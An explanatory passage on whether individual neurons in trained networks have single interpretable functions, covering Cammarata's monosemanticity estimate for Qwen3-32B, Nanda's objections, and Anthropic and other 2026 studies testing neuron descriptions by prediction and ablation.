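A trained network calculates many quantities between input and output, and some of these might serve as ready-made columns. Each neuron combines numbers from earlier in the network into a new number, its activation. Nobody chose what each neuron should measure, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that this neuron simply detects V-shapes. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately.

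That estimate depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers Cammarata's definition too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic used a different test, which examined what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still have more than one use across different cases. For example, one neuron promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

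The values in a hand-engineered column follow from its definition, whereas a description of a neuron is a hypothesis based on the neuron's values and needs testing. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave written descriptions of neurons to another model, which used them to predict whether a neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, but this test is fairly easy because a description such as "Colorado" could pass even if the neuron also responded to other states. In a harder test, they switched neurons off and replaced their activations with values simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way. The descriptions therefore capture much of what the neurons do, but they are too incomplete to serve as definitions.

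Describing every neuron would also not explain how the neurons work together. Nanda raises this concern in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, and doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break networks down into understandable components and explain how they interact. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model behaved badly in a particular case.
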